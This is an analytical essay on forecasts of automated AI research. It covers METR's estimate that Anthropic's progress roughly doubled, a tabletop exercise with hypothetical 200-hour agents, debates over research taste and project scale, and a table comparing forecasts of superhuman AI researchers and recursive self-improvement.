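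METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's share of the increase implies an AI progress multiplier of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the multiplier would be about 1.3.

Working backward from 1.7 gives some evidence on the exponent, a. If a is 0.55, the uplift to labor must be about 2.6 times, close to Kwa's own estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic. If a is 0.19, the uplift must be about 16 times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12, according to Cotra, but people have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 16 would also require AI to speed up at least about 94% of the original work. In August, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, though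 people may be much faster in the rest too. A value well above 0.19 therefore seems more likely, but this evidence doesn't rule out the lower exponent.

The researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks progress this fast rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel out the benefit of extra labor. He still thinks such a shortage could slow research later. He therefore now expects full automation substantially sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

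The assessment is also evidence of what humans still contribute. Progress had roughly doubled, but AI could not autonomously make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

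Readers can't check that last finding, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and most of the other key evidence, saying this material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

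The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements did not closely match its private ones. Its public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference matters because an AI-driven doubling of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

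### A rehearsal with 200-hour agents

Measurements of current agents can't show which human tasks will hold research back once agents are much better. METR tried to find out in March 2026 with a tabletop exercise that Kwa designed and ran. A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, but pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours while everyone else still had the technology of February 2026. The players wrote down what they and their agents did each hour, and got through two simulated days in two hours.

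The imaginary agents succeeded on half of 200-hour tasks and 80% of 40-hour tasks when the results were easy to check. Kwa decided how well they did on other work. METR expected such agents in 12 to 18 months. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from the one-week level that METR reported in November, agents will reach 200 hours around July 2027.

Most participants thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with the agents of February 2026. The imaginary horizon was about 17 times as long as the real one, so even by this optimistic guess, speed rises much more slowly than the horizon. If a 17-fold increase in the horizon makes people three times as fast, each doubling makes them about 1.3 times as fast.

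Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time writing down goals and understanding results. They found prioritizing easier because agents could try the top three ideas instead of only the best one, but they found it much harder to keep track of several parallel projects. They also had to plan their days so that the agents had a long, well-defined job to do overnight.

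Kwa sketched a schedule for a future METR paper that would take about 42 days, or roughly 1,000 hours. Agents would work for about eight of those hours, not counting the evaluations themselves, so agents that worked instantly would save only about eight hours. Much of the remaining time would be spent waiting, including ten days for access to an unreleased model, ten days for other models to be trained for the experiment, five days for internal review and 14 days for an AI company to read the findings.

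Only part of that time is a human contribution as defined here. A review can improve a paper, but a ten-day wait for access does not, and a company could shorten the wait by changing its procedures. The METR economist Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could also predict reviewers' comments, survey results or benchmark scores. A researcher could then fix the predictable problems before asking anyone. METR could test this now by having agents predict reviewers' comments on real drafts and counting how many they get right.

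The game is better evidence about which tasks slow the work than about the size of the uplift, because players estimated the uplift after two hours of imagining success. METR also studies models rather than building them, so at a company like Anthropic, more of the waiting would probably be for training runs and less for outside review. Kwa has proposed a version of the game for AI research itself.

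### Whether taste will yield to training

Forecasts differ mostly in what they assume about the work left to humans, above all research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, treats taste as a skill that improves along with the others. It places AI systems on a scale of human research taste and extends the recent trend in a straight line. In the typical run of its more detailed model, AI had already reached the median researcher's level of taste by September 2026.

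The best argument for this view is that taste has been improving even without a good way to train it directly. Newer Claude models did better on Anthropic's next-step test, and METR's researchers found the latest evaluation designs close to usable, while those from a year earlier were clearly inadequate. Taste may also be easier to learn in AI research than in most fields, because a company has records of thousands of past experiments with known results and could train a model to predict which ideas worked.

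However, nobody has measured taste well enough to know how long the trend will last. Lifland and colleagues infer the level of taste from the runs of their model that match METR's estimate of acceleration. If Anthropic sped up for another reason, such as better engineering, the inferred level would be too high.

Taste will probably also improve more slowly than coding, because feedback on it is scarcer. An agent that can test its program in one minute could get more than 40,000 results in a month, but only one from a research direction that takes a month to evaluate. Even that result may be misleading, because an idea can fail through poor execution or work only on small models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

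AI can improve quickly at both coding and research taste even as the gap between them widens. If coding improves tenfold while taste improves threefold, AI's taste could still surpass that of human researchers soon. The evidence for slower progress in taste is stronger than the evidence for a lasting human advantage.

### Large acceleration with people still involved

Others think the dispute over taste matters less because most progress in AI comes from routine work. On this view, a company doesn't need agents with brilliant ideas if its agents can tune, test and combine known ideas much faster than people can. Even with people still doing 10% of the original work, progress could be up to 3.5 times as fast, assuming an exponent of 0.55.

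In April, Anthropic considered this possibility unlikely by default. It expected dramatic acceleration to require AI that could replace many of its senior researchers or that had extreme abilities in a few core areas. A month later, METR (2026) criticized the company's earlier risk report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's November estimate suggests this criticism was right, since progress had roughly doubled while people still had to handle the most important parts of training.

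Full automation still matters. If most progress is routine, the human share of the work may be small, but it limits progress until agents can do that work or people find ways to avoid it. Agents may also use up routine improvements before new ideas run out, in which case the human share would grow again.

### Whether a project is more than its tasks

Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-created Google Docs, doubts that agents can take over whole projects just by getting better at tasks. In late 2025, Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* compared two programs he helped build. Three people wrote the first version of Google Docs in four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for searching the records that large web applications produce, took about 100 person-years.

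On Scalyr, engineers had to look at a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole class of them. After losing their largest customer, they spent months deciding on a new strategy and years carrying it out. Newman argues that his younger self couldn't have done this, though he was good enough for the first project. An agent whose memory disappears at the end of its session also doesn't learn about the rest of the system by finishing a subtask, as a person does.

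Newman therefore wouldn't call software engineering fully automated until AI could lead projects of 100 person-years. He calculated that getting there from a two-hour horizon would take about 16 doublings. If each doubling took seven months, agents would reach that horizon around the beginning of 2035, and reliable performance would take longer. If each took four months, he expected full automation in the early 2030s.

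His method gives an earlier date with METR's newer figures. One hundred person-years is 200,000 hours, about 12.3 doublings from a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would succeed on half of projects of that size by about mid-2030. In March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, the same trend gives a horizon of around 870 hours, or five months of one person's work.

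Whether five months is enough depends on how large AI research projects are. A reader who works on language models told Newman that an average research project takes three or four months, and that even large ones are easy to divide. If so, OpenAI's target is close to the trend, though Newman called it clearly inconsistent with the trend at the time. But METR measures horizons on well-specified tasks, and the research program that connects many such projects may be more like Scalyr. Agents have already done months of work on software, but that software was easy to check, usually because people had decided beforehand what it should do, so this work is weaker evidence against Newman than it first appears.

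### Institutions as the slowest part

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They expect people and organizations to determine how quickly AI affects the world, because laws, habits and business procedures change more slowly than models. Their argument is mainly about what happens outside AI companies, so a company could still fully automate its research while hospitals were deciding whether to use a model from the year before.

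Inside an AI company, procedures can also be the slowest part, as the tabletop exercise showed, but competition gives companies a strong reason to shorten them. A law or company rule might still keep people in charge by requiring human approval before each large training run, even if the agents no longer benefited from human advice. The human share of the work would then stay above zero, and Amdahl's limit would apply for as long as the rule did. Forecasts that extrapolate technical ability don't include such choices.

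### Current forecasts

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect automation earlier. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By 10 November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

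Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Because this definition compares AI alone with people alone, a company could reach this point and still get better results by keeping some people to work with the AI.

OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, so it could meet the target with a human share well above zero. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned on 22 November that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). That speedup wouldn't require full automation.

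Two other estimates predate METR's assessment. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, by the end of 2028, according to the investor news service Futunn. In April, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the same date at just under 30%. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so his April estimate probably doesn't reflect what he thinks now.

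| Forecast | Date made | What it predicts | What happens to the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Thoughts (Newman) | Late 2025 | Automated software engineering in the 2030s | Stays substantial until AI can lead very large projects |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Just under 30% chance of full automation by end of 2028 | Falls to zero |
| Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by end of 2028 | Depends on how much human help the term allows |
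| OpenAI | September 2026 | Target of an automated researcher by March 2028 | People supervise |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | AI no longer needs people, but they might still add something |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods for their November forecasts, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the forecasts are not fully independent because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. The model may have been wrong about AI, or the measurement may be too high. They haven't settled on an explanation for the model's error.

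Data from ordinary work suggest slower automation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's horizons would predict. People's habit of stepping in may explain part of the gap, as with OpenAI's success rates. The figures still suggest a longer period of shared work than the shortest forecasts do, though it is unclear how much longer.

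Another popular method extrapolates from Anthropic's measure of how much of its research and development Claude leads. The analyst Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude's share rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. If it keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds multiplying by the same factor every six months, it passes 90% by February 2027.

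Either line would show when Claude leads the work under human supervision. In August, the share of work that Claude did with full autonomy was still zero, so it has no upward trend to extend.
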